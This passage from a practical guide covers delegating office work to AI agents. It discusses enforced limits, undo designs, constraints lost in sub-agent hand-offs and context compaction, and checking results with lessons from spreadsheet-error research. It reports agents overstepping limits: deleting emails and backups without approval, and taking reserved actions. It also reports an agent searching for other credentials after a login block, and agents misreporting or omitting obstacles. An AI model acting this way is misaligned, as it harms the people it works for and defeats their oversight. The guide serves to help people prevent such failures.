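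The people who set their own rules were the least protected. About 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead in their group, compared with about 40% when people approved every action and 46% with the automated check. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The study compared whole designs, so it can't explain why this group approved more. It shows that an "ask" rule protects only people who read the question, whereas a "never" rule needs no further attention.

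### Limits that work when nobody is reading

An agent can fail to follow a written instruction. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from a real inbox. An enforced limit, by contrast, is built into the software that runs the tools or the system that holds the records. Ji and colleagues recommend setting some limits at this level so that they still hold when the model and harness both fail.

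- **Narrow access:** The agent can open only the systems and fields that the job needs. For the supplier job, it needs order dates, contracts and archive status, but not bank details.
- **Read-only by default:** The agent can search and make lists, but can't change anything until someone approves. The software can then let it change only the 155 suppliers on the approved list. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly advises keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.
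- **Working on a copy:** The agent changes a copy of the register, and the officer compares the two before loading the new version. If a colleague updates the original in the meantime, loading the copy could erase that update.
- **Undo and version history:** Somebody can restore the old record, though not everything that depended on it. Making the emergency repair firm active again won't place the order that the register refused overnight. Backups also need to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent reportedly deleted the backups along with the database at the software company PocketOS.
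- **A cap on changes:** The tool refuses to change more than a set number of records. The rewritten supplier request told the agent to stop and ask above 200, but a cap in the tool would work even if the agent forgot.
- **Confirmation for irreversible acts:** The software holds actions such as deletions and external emails until a person confirms them. If these are the only prompts, people have fewer to read and may read them more carefully.

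A cap of 200 would stop an agent from archiving all 1,200 suppliers, but not from archiving all 180 inactive ones, including the 25 with open contracts. Smaller batches would limit the damage. If the agent ignored contracts and took ten suppliers at random, the chance of at least one mistake in that batch would be

1 − (155/180 × 154/179 × … × 146/171) ≈ 0.79

With a batch of 20, the chance rises to 96%. The officer would still have to notice the mistake, so the batch report should give each supplier's contract status. Even if the officer missed it, the agent could have changed only 20 suppliers before it had to stop.

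### NaSh, a design built around undo

NaSh is a tool for giving computer commands in ordinary language. Gyawali and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a language model will sometimes do the wrong thing and that the user may notice only much later.

A common way to make changes safely is to store them in a separate layer, called an overlay, and leave the original files unchanged. The user can then discard the layer. But other programs can't read the changes until the user accepts them, and after that the user can't undo them.

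NaSh instead changes the real files straight away and keeps the old versions in the layer. Other programs can use the new files immediately, and the user can still undo the changes until the disk runs short of space. The user can also undo one operation without undoing later ones, or restore only some of its files.

Suppose an agent renames 300 files and edits a price list on Monday, and a colleague updates the price list on Thursday. On Friday, the officer discovers that the renaming was wrong. With NaSh, the officer could restore the file names and keep the current price list. If the officer tried to restore Monday's price list too, the software could compare version numbers and warn that this would overwrite Thursday's work. Detecting that another program had already used the prices would be much harder.

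After each operation, NaSh would list every file added, changed or deleted. It would take this list from the stored layer, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the model's account of what it had done.

NaSh can't undo an email or a payment, so it blocks contact with outside services unless the user allows it. To reduce interruptions, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that NaSh delay outside requests, continue any work that doesn't depend on them, and then ask the user about several at once. They also propose that outside services offer their own undo functions, with time limits. If a job used one service with a 30-day limit and another with a one-hour limit, the user would have an hour to undo the whole job.

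The design hasn't been tested with users, and it covers files on a single computer. A supplier register is often an online service, in which case NaSh could block changes to it but couldn't undo them. The officer would have to rely on whatever history the register keeps.

### Choosing limits by reversibility and reach

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* based their permission decisions on scope and risk, among other things, and cared whether they could undo an action. An office can use similar criteria to choose limits before the agent starts:

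1. List everything the agent could do with its current access, including things the job doesn't require.
2. Remove access for anything the job doesn't require.
3. For each remaining action, find out who can reverse it, how long that takes and whether there is a deadline. Test this by changing one record and restoring it.
4. Work out the action's reach, meaning how many records it changes, who depends on them and whether it affects anyone outside the organisation.
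5. Choose a limit from the grid below.

| | Few records or people | Many records or people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to reverse | The agent acts and reports what it did | A person approves the list, and the agent works in capped batches |
| Hard to reverse | A person confirms each action | The agent prepares the work, and a person carries it out |

For the supplier request, this might produce the following limits.

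| Action | How to reverse it | Reach | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read order dates and contracts | Nothing to reverse, but the agent may see confidential terms | Two systems | Read-only access |
| Archive suppliers | Restore their old status | 155 suppliers and anyone who orders from them | Save the old statuses, approve the list, start with 20 |
| Delete suppliers | Perhaps impossible | Purchasing, finance and audit | No permission |
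| Email the purchasing team | Impossible once people have read it | Eleven people | The agent writes a draft, and the officer sends it |
| Email suppliers | Impossible | Up to 180 outside firms | Block outside addresses |
| Change a setting that all suppliers share | Usually possible | 1,200 suppliers | No permission |

The saved statuses would let somebody restore all the suppliers at once. The officer probably can't set most of these limits, but can give the table to the administrator who can.

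### What the limits cost

Every approval makes the work wait for a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away when the agent kept asking for permission. In the supplier job, archiving 155 suppliers in batches of 20 would take eight batches. The officer could allow larger batches after the first two go well, but a later mistake could then affect more suppliers.

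Limits also block legitimate work. If an administrator forgets to give the agent access to the contracts system, the agent can't finish the job safely. A blocked agent may also look for a way around the limit. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude got a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Isolating an agent from other systems is safer, but someone has to set up access to each new resource it needs.

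People who get tired of prompts and blocked work may give the agent broad access. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These were mostly people doing software work, but an office administrator could similarly give an agent full control of the register because setting up narrower access takes longer. A reusable "archive suppliers" permission that expires after each job would make narrow access just as quick to choose.

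## Passing the goal to other agents without losing its limits

The officer's exception for the 25 suppliers with open contracts protects them only if it reaches the agent that does the archiving, which may not be the agent the officer wrote to. A main agent writes new instructions for each sub-agent. It can leave out a limit, add a detail that nobody gave it, or fail to detect that something went wrong.

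### What a sub-agent receives

Splitting a job among sub-agents can save time because they work in parallel. It also keeps long search results and error messages out of the main agent's prompt, since each sub-agent has its own.

The drawback is that a sub-agent starts with very little information. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checked proofs in which a sub-agent works only from the instructions, notes and files that the main agent assigns. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a harness for personal agents, calls the link between main agent and sub-agent "fundamentally a prompt". The main agent describes the task in ordinary language, and the sub-agent interprets it and returns only the result.

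Suppose the officer asks an agent to remove inactive suppliers but keep any with open contracts. This invented example shows how the exception could be lost.

| Hand-off | Text | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer to main agent | "Archive the inactive suppliers, but keep any with open contracts." | Nothing yet |
| Main agent to first sub-agent | "Check these 180 closed accounts for contracts." | Nobody said the accounts were closed |
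| First sub-agent to main agent | "Check complete. No open contracts found." | It couldn't log in to the contracts system, so it searched the notes in the supplier register |
| Main agent to second sub-agent | "Archive these 180." | The exception is gone |

The mistake is harder to catch because the last instruction is precise. Ji and colleagues found that agents ask more questions when a target is vague, but the second sub-agent receives a list of 180 names and has nothing unclear to ask about.

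### Looking up facts through another agent

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on simple lookups: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Each request covered independent facts that a main agent could easily divide among other agents.

The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four set-ups. In the two with delegation, the main agent couldn't search the web and saw only the sub-agents' final answers. The researchers also separated facts available before the models' training ended from newer ones.

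| Set-up | Correct, older facts | Correct, newer facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Main agent may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Main agent must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation brought no overall gain on older facts and lowered scores by about ten percentage points on newer ones, even though the delegated set-ups could run twice as many searches in total. The result on newer facts is more relevant to an office, because a model is unlikely to have learned about an organisation's own suppliers in training.

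Results varied widely around the averages. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about recent growth rates, its accuracy fell from 89% to 35%. In six of eight comparisons, the smallest model, from Qwen, did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone.

Main agents often added details to the questions they passed on. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title referred to, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for newer ones. When it was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told a sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. Single agents also added wrong details to their searches, though less often, and they could compare those details with the search results.

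Sub-agents also failed to report problems. In one run, a website's access rules blocked a sub-agent looking for World Bank figures. The main agent didn't learn of this and sent more requests that hit the same block. When a website refused access to a page, single agents still got about 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. Delegated set-ups did worse on newer facts in general, so unreported failures may account for only part of that gap.

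### Delegation on workplace tasks

Lookups are simpler than most office jobs. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 166 workplace tasks, such as managing course records, analysing company data and producing reports. They judged in advance that sub-agents should help with 89 of the tasks and that one agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. Each model tried every task alone and then with specialised sub-agents available.

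| Model | Used sub-agents on tasks that didn't need them | Change in success rate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.8% | +10.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.7% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | +4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | −21.7 |

Some of the gains had little to do with sub-agents. Kimi-K3 did better in 130 cases, meaning it succeeded where it had failed alone, or succeeded more cheaply or in fewer steps. In 89 of those cases, it hadn't delegated anything.

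When GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of these failures to errors that spread from one agent to the next. In one task, a sub-agent did a few steps of analysis and returned an incomplete summary, which other sub-agents relied on to create a spreadsheet and emails. The model failed after 41 steps, although it had solved the same task alone in 21.

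When the researchers gave the DeepSeek model an ideal plan for delegating, it was about as successful as a single agent and somewhat faster, but it still cost roughly three times as much, based on their cost score.

Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) also report delegation results in *The Harness Effect*, but they work for Writer, which sells an agent platform, and they tested Writer's own harness. Writer's Palmyra X6 model completed 86% of delegation tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85%, while the other four models ranged from 42% to 70%. The researchers didn't run the same tasks with a single agent, so the results can't show whether delegation helped. They do suggest that an office should be wary of giving a cheap model this kind of work. The paper's main result, a 41% cut in cost per task, compares two whole harnesses, so it doesn't measure the effect of delegation.

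### How often agents overstep a limit

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents keep to a user's limits. Its 600 tasks cover areas such as finance, human resources and healthcare. In each task, the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions until they approve them, but the agents have tools for both the preparation and the reserved actions. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has a tool that can fax it.

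Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. Networks of equal agents that passed work among themselves did so in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors split up the work and agents at the bottom used the tools, the rate was 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed the required steps in 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two arrangements, so an office that measured only finished work would prefer a hierarchy.

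The rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more hand-offs, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. But networks of eight equal agents stayed below 1% on average, which suggests that adding agents doesn't by itself raise the rate.

A language model checked the logs to see whether each limit had weakened or disappeared before it reached the agent that acted. More than seven in ten losses happened at the first hand-off. The next table averages the results for four kinds of hierarchy and includes teams that combine GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model.

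| Main agent | Agents using the tools | Limit weakened or lost | Reserved action taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The mixed team overstepped more than either model working with copies of itself. Sol often weakened the limit when it restated the task, but when Sol also did the work, it rarely took the reserved action. Nano took it more often, so testing Sol alone wouldn't reveal the danger. Offices have a financial reason to choose this combination, because an expensive model plans the job and a cheap one does most of the work.

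Lost limits can't explain all of these results. Teams made up only of Nano took reserved actions in 9.4% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing limit in 1.7%. For Qwen3.7 Plus with three levels of supervisors, the figures were 33.5% and 1.3%. The judge may have missed some losses, but it caught 83% of those that people found in a separate check. It seems more likely that many agents received the limit and broke it. Passing on the officer's exception is necessary, but the register also needs enforced limits.

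### When a requirement becomes a remark

A limit can also stay in the instructions but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sharing a document outside the company. The hand-off note includes the missing approval but describes it as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and still asks to send the document.

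Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of note across 1,296 runs. When the note left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the requirement stopped being binding in 76.7% of runs, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. When the note carried the requirement unchanged, neither happened. These rates are too high to represent ordinary hand-offs, because the researchers designed the notes to put requirements under pressure and told the receiving agent that caveats weren't binding. But an agent could easily turn the officer's exception into "be aware that some suppliers may have contracts", which no longer forbids anything.

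### How small losses add up

Suppose a request has six limits, and each has a 95% chance of surviving a hand-off. If the losses are independent, the chance that all six survive three hand-offs is

0.95^(6 × 3) = 0.95^18 ≈ 0.40

If a limit has a 95% chance of surviving each hand-off, it has an 86% chance of surviving three (0.95³), and all six limits survive only about 40% of the time. For all six to survive nine times out of ten, each would need a 99.4% chance of surviving every hand-off.

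The 95% is invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that each limit is kept or lost independently. If the main agent instead copies or drops the whole paragraph of limits, the chance of all six arriving is 0.95³, or 86%. Real hand-offs probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

The calculation also gives every hand-off the same risk, but Xu and colleagues found that most losses occurred at the first one. If the officer can check only one internal message, it should be the main agent's first instruction to a sub-agent.

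### When a conversation gets too long

An agent can also lose a limit without delegating, when the harness shortens a long conversation into a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then continues from that summary, much as a sub-agent works from a hand-off note.

This reportedly happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive." Yue told other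 users that she had tried to remove every such instruction but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the limit. Repeating the limit in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

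In a larger test, summaries kept only 17% of such limits on average. The researchers mostly used small or older models, and they built many of the long conversations by joining unrelated ones, so a limit from the beginning could reasonably have seemed out of date. In one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90% of the limits at 10,000 tokens, and fewer as the conversations grew towards 100,000.

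Stronger models on more realistic work also lost limits. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and about two were missing after the tenth. Summaries of real conversations between users and coding agents left out instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build.

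This didn't show up in the agents' scores. For the two models that could handle the longest texts, compacting more often made no measurable difference. An agent can reopen its files to see what it was building, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. The officer's exception would be safer in a saved instruction or a file that the agent must reread before each batch.

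### What helps

Xu and colleagues tested a separate agent that read the user's own words and set a rule for each tool: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. Software then checked every action against those rules, regardless of the sub-agents' instructions. Agents took reserved actions less often with every model, and completion fell by only 1.6 points overall.

They also tried attaching the rules to each hand-off and letting agents tighten them but never loosen them. This stopped all the reserved actions. But agents tightened the rules so much that the software blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the job required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. In both tests, the software automatically approved any action that needed a person's confirmation. An office where a person reviews these actions could prevent more mistakes but would wait longer.

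Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts the limits from a conversation into a separate list and adds that list to every summary. The tool kept more than 90% of the limits, and models given the resulting text followed them in at least 93% of test questions.

Sun and colleagues repaired damaged hand-off notes by adding four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The order to stop seems to matter most. In a related test, adding it alone also brought forbidden actions to zero, whereas naming only the missing approval left them at 73.4%. For the second sub-agent, that suggests something like this:

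"Do not archive any supplier with an open contract. If you can't confirm a supplier's contract status, leave it unchanged and report its name. Only the purchasing officer can make exceptions. The officer's original request is attached."

**Reporting failures upward.** A sub-agent's report of failure helps only if the main agent responds to it sensibly. Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report any web page they couldn't open. When GPT-5 had to delegate, its accuracy on recent growth rates rose from 35% to 44% with this instruction, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73% to 64%.

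**Agreeing the form of the result.** Writer's harness limits each sub-agent's summary to eight kilobytes and keeps its sources separately, but Ali and colleagues didn't test this feature by itself. For the supplier job, the first sub-agent could return a table with each supplier's name, its contract status, and the system where the agent found that status. The table should allow "Could not check" as a status. A failed login would then show up as "Could not check" in 180 rows, instead of being hidden behind a summary such as "No open contracts found".

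In Sun and colleagues' experiment, telling the receiving agent to request human approval eliminated forbidden actions, but no person took part. None of these studies tested whether a sub-agent's question reaches the person who can answer it. The main agent may answer it instead, using the same mistaken assumption that caused the question. To prevent this, the officer could tell the main agent, "Send me any question about contracts word for word, and don't answer it yourself."

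*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a broader framework in which handing over a task also means settling who has authority, who is responsible, where the boundaries lie and what the person intends. The framework covers delegation among people as well as agents. It is a proposal for designing such systems and doesn't provide evidence that any of these remedies works.

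### When colleagues reuse a saved agent

A saved agent passes a goal from its author to colleagues who may never have discussed it. None of the studies above tested this, but similar losses seem likely.

Suppose the officer saves the supplier job with "inactive" defined as no orders in twelve months. That works for stationery and laptops. A colleague in facilities then runs it on a list that includes a lift-inspection firm, which gets one order every two years and has no standing contract. The agent follows its instructions and archives a firm that the building needs. The officer knew the definition suited only regular purchases but didn't include that in the instructions.

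An agent may also reuse an old approval for something it didn't cover. If the saved text includes "finance has approved archiving these suppliers", which was true of the 155 suppliers on the first list, the agent may apply it in March to a list that finance has never seen. Sun and colleagues tested a similar problem with hand-off notes that cited an earlier case or exception, and agents took a forbidden action in 24.2% of runs. The officer should leave approvals out of the saved instructions, or record the date and exact list for each one.

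Saving the reason for each rule would also help. The colleague in facilities can see that the rule doesn't fit if it reads "Twelve months, because we order from most suppliers every quarter." The instructions should name the departments the agent is for and the systems it must be able to open.

Before sharing the agent, the officer could ask someone from another department to read its instructions and mark which of ten suppliers it would archive. Any disagreement would point to something the officer knew but hadn't written down.

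## Checking finished work, with lessons from spreadsheet errors

At the end of the supplier job, the agent tells the purchasing officer, "I archived 155 inactive suppliers and left the 25 with open contracts unchanged." The officer has to decide whether to believe it. Office staff have faced much the same decision since the 1980s with spreadsheets, which are the longest record of untrained people instructing computers. People get most formulas right, but when they check for errors they find only about 60% of them, and they are far too confident in their own work.

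### How often people get a formula wrong

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and, on average, got 3.9% of cells wrong. Researchers usually count a cell only if the error began there, so one wrong price that spoils ten totals is a single error. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code across four large collections of software inspections. Because people make mistakes at similar rates in other mental work of the same difficulty, Panko argues that spreadsheet programs aren't to blame.

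An earlier review, Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, sorts the errors that change a result into three kinds:

- Mechanical errors are slips, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell.
- Logic errors come from using the wrong formula for the job, or writing the right one incorrectly.
- Omission errors leave out something the calculation needs.

In one experiment, 45% of errors were logical, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. In another, 53% were omissions. The second task involved building walls, and the instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, so one wall takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Nearly all the omissions came from people who left out one of these three numbers. Someone who forgets the crew size gets 24 hours, which looks reasonable.

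An officer who forgets to mention open contracts makes the same kind of error, and an agent that counts invoices instead of orders makes a logic error, but the finished register looks tidy in both cases.

Experience helps less than one might expect. Panko describes a study that compared undergraduates with two groups of business students, one with little spreadsheet experience and one with at least 250 hours of it. The three groups' error rates didn't differ significantly, though the most experienced group had only 17 people.

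### What "90% contain errors" counts

The often-repeated claim that about 90% of spreadsheets contain errors comes from audits, in which outsiders inspect spreadsheets that organisations use. In Panko's 2016 review, 94% of 85 audited spreadsheets had at least one error. A spreadsheet counts towards that figure even if only one cell among thousands is wrong, so the claim doesn't mean that 90% of results are wrong.

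The audits also counted different things.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | What the auditors counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK tax officials | 273 | 11% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major errors" |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | Issues raised about early versions |
| Powell and colleagues | 25 | 64% | Errors that the builder confirmed |

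In a 2000 review, Panko reported errors in 24% of audited spreadsheets overall. The figure was that low mainly because the review included 273 tax spreadsheets. In the audits from 1997 onwards, which generally used better methods, 91% of spreadsheets had errors.

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined the evidence behind the 94% figure and a related claim that 5.2% of cells are wrong. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no definition of an error. The 30 spreadsheets from Lawrence and Lee made up 70% of the sample for the 5.2% figure. Reviewers of those spreadsheets had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the formulas in the first versions, which the builders then revised six times on average.

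Excluding those 30 spreadsheets leaves 13 and lowers the average share of cells with errors from 5.2% to about 1.3%. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error falls only from 94% to about 91%. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about cells much more than the claim about whole spreadsheets.

Some low figures are doubtful too. In an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, whereas the more intensive inspections that Panko cites took about a week of one person's time. They also couldn't ask the builders what the formulas were meant to do. The error rate also depends on whether one counts mistakes or affected cells, since each mistake in that audit affected about ten cells on average, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets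 using Bayesian Statistics* (2009).

Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) did talk to the builders for a second audit, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They inspected 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and raised 381 issues, but only 117 turned out to be errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The builders had volunteered spreadsheets they understood well, so the sample may be better than average.

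Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%, but the largest changed one by over $100 million.

An agent can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. If it searches by invoice date instead of order date, it may find the correct 155 suppliers this month and the wrong ones next month.

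### Small error rates over many steps

A low error rate per step can still make an error likely somewhere in a long job. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If a reviewer finds and corrects 60% of errors, the rate per step falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the chance that at least one error remains is

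1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33

The next table repeats the calculation for 155 steps, one for each supplier, and for a review that catches 83% of errors.

| Steps | No review | Review catches 60% | Review catches 83% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 64% | 33% | 16% |
| 155 | 96% | 71% | 41% |

The 2% is only an illustration, not an estimate of how often agents make mistakes. Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if the agent applies one rule to the whole list. A wrong definition of "inactive" could affect dozens of suppliers at once, so it is easier to find by checking a few examples. That check is much less likely to catch an isolated mistake, such as archiving one firm in place of another with a similar name.

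### What reviewers find

The 60% in the calculation is the average detection rate that Panko reports from nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one of them, people working alone found 63% of the errors, while teams of three found 83%.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) found that the teams' whole gain came from pooling errors that individuals had already found, and that discussing the spreadsheet added nothing. It estimated that pooling the work of three people who had never met as a group would correct 81% of errors. An office can therefore get most of the benefit by asking people to check separately and then combining their lists.

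Three people together found only 83% of the errors. If each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, they would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³), so people tend to miss the same errors. A second checker from finance would probably find more of the missed errors than another person from purchasing who shares the officer's assumptions.

Software can catch some errors that people miss. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports results from an earlier thesis by Warren Anderson. He planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet, asked 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience to find them, and also tried 11 checking tools.

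| Planted error | Found by people | Found by tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| A variable left out of a formula | 58% | 18% |
| A total that includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 | 37% | 27% |

Planted errors may be easier for tools to find than real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 mistakes of their own. Other students found 56% of the mistakes. Two checking tools had 970 chances to flag an error and gave a useful warning five times.

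Most of these mistakes were in the plan. The builder entered what they intended, but the intention was wrong. Reviewers found 48% of the planning mistakes and 69% of the mistakes in carrying out the plan. The result doesn't show that checking software is useless, because Aurigemma and Panko didn't test the tools' maps of a spreadsheet's structure, which revealed 43% of the errors recorded in Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 spreadsheets. But software can't easily detect a wrong intention that was carried out correctly.

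Many people just look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko thinks this is worth doing, but calls it a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that doesn't work, when it is the only check. Seeing how a result was produced doesn't necessarily help either. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could see the formulas found no more errors than those who saw only the numbers. Similarly, an officer who reads an agent's long log line by line may find no more errors than one who reads only the result.

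### Why builders don't check enough

In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) asked 80 students to build a two-year income forecast and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. Students working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made at least one error. Students in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups' estimates were more accurate mainly because the groups made fewer errors, not because they were less confident.

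When the researchers told one class the results and asked who had got the task right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

Finding a few errors can make people more overconfident, because they take it as proof that they are good at finding errors. Someone who skips the check also finishes sooner, and usually nothing bad happens straight away. In a second experiment, Panko told some students how many people had previously got the task wrong, and this warning was modestly successful. Detailed feedback on a person's own mistakes may work better, but people who never check their work don't get that feedback.

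Builders of AI workflows can misjudge their work too. *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2025) reports a study in which people built workflows for testing language models, both with and without an assistant that produced a first draft. Independent experts rated the workflows built with the assistant significantly higher, but the builders thought they had been about equally successful both times. The assistant ran on models from 2024, so the finding about its quality is out of date. The builders' poor judgement is still a reason for someone other than the author to test a saved agent.

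### Help with testing

Simple advice reduces errors somewhat. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which students received advice on planning a layout, keeping formulas simple, or testing. These groups averaged 4.2 to 4.6 errors, compared with 6.4 for students who received no advice. But more information isn't always better. In another study, people who received a list of error types found more poor practices but fewer wrong numbers.

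Margaret Burnett and other researchers developed "What You See Is What You Test", a method for testing a spreadsheet while building it. Users try different inputs and mark the results they judge correct, and the cell borders change colour to show how thoroughly each formula has been tested. *WYSIWYT Testing in the Spreadsheet Paradigm* (Rothermel, Cook, Burnett and colleagues, 2000) found that people with this aid tested more effectively and efficiently, even without training in testing, and were less overconfident.

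A saved agent could have a similar display that lists each rule in its instructions and shows whether a test has covered it. The officer might then notice that the exception for open contracts had passed three tests, but that nobody had tested the exception for newly registered firms.

Another old method is to enter the same data twice and compare the two versions. Panko recommends it because typing errors are mostly random, so a person is unlikely to make the same one twice. Running the same agent twice is less reliable, because both runs may misread "inactive" in the same way. Differences between the runs are worth investigating, but agreement doesn't prove the result is right.

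### Where an agent differs from a spreadsheet

An agent's work can be harder to check than a spreadsheet formula. The formula stays in its cell, where anyone can open it, and gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same. An agent acts once, on records that colleagues may change an hour later, and a second run may go differently, as Huang and colleagues found by repeating tasks.

Unlike a spreadsheet, the agent also describes its own work. This description is convenient, but it can contradict what happened, as some of the agents' final messages did in PersonaCUABench.

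Newer models don't necessarily report their work better. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, but an office agent that runs the models through other software may not have those instructions.

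In the supplier job, the agent might fail to log in to the contracts system and not mention it. The officer could sensibly ask it to list everything it couldn't open, check or finish, but the same agent would write that list, so it can't replace looking at the records.

An agent's work is in one respect easier to check than a complex spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the only way to find the right answer for such a spreadsheet may be to build a second one. The officer already has an approved list of 155 suppliers, and ordinary software can compare it with the register in seconds. People find only about 60% of errors when they check by reading, but the software's comparison doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The officer can then concentrate on whether the approved list is right.

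### Checking the supplier job

The officer could check the work as follows.

1. **Save the starting point.** Export the whole register before the agent starts, and keep the copy where the agent can't change it.
2. **Compare before and after.** Export the register again and match the two versions by supplier number. Compare every field, because the agent may have changed an address or payment term as well as the status.
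3. **Count what changed.** Write down the expected numbers before looking at the actual ones.
4. **Sample records that should be untouched.** Open some of them on screen and look for changes to attachments, notes and anything else that the export leaves out.
5. **Check the odd cases by hand.** These are the suppliers most likely to expose a wrong rule.

For the third step, the officer might expect these numbers.

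| What to count | Expected |
| --- | --- |
| Suppliers in the register, before and after | 1,200 |
| Suppliers newly archived | 155 |
| Archived suppliers that aren't on the approved list | 0 |
| Approved suppliers that are still active | 0 |
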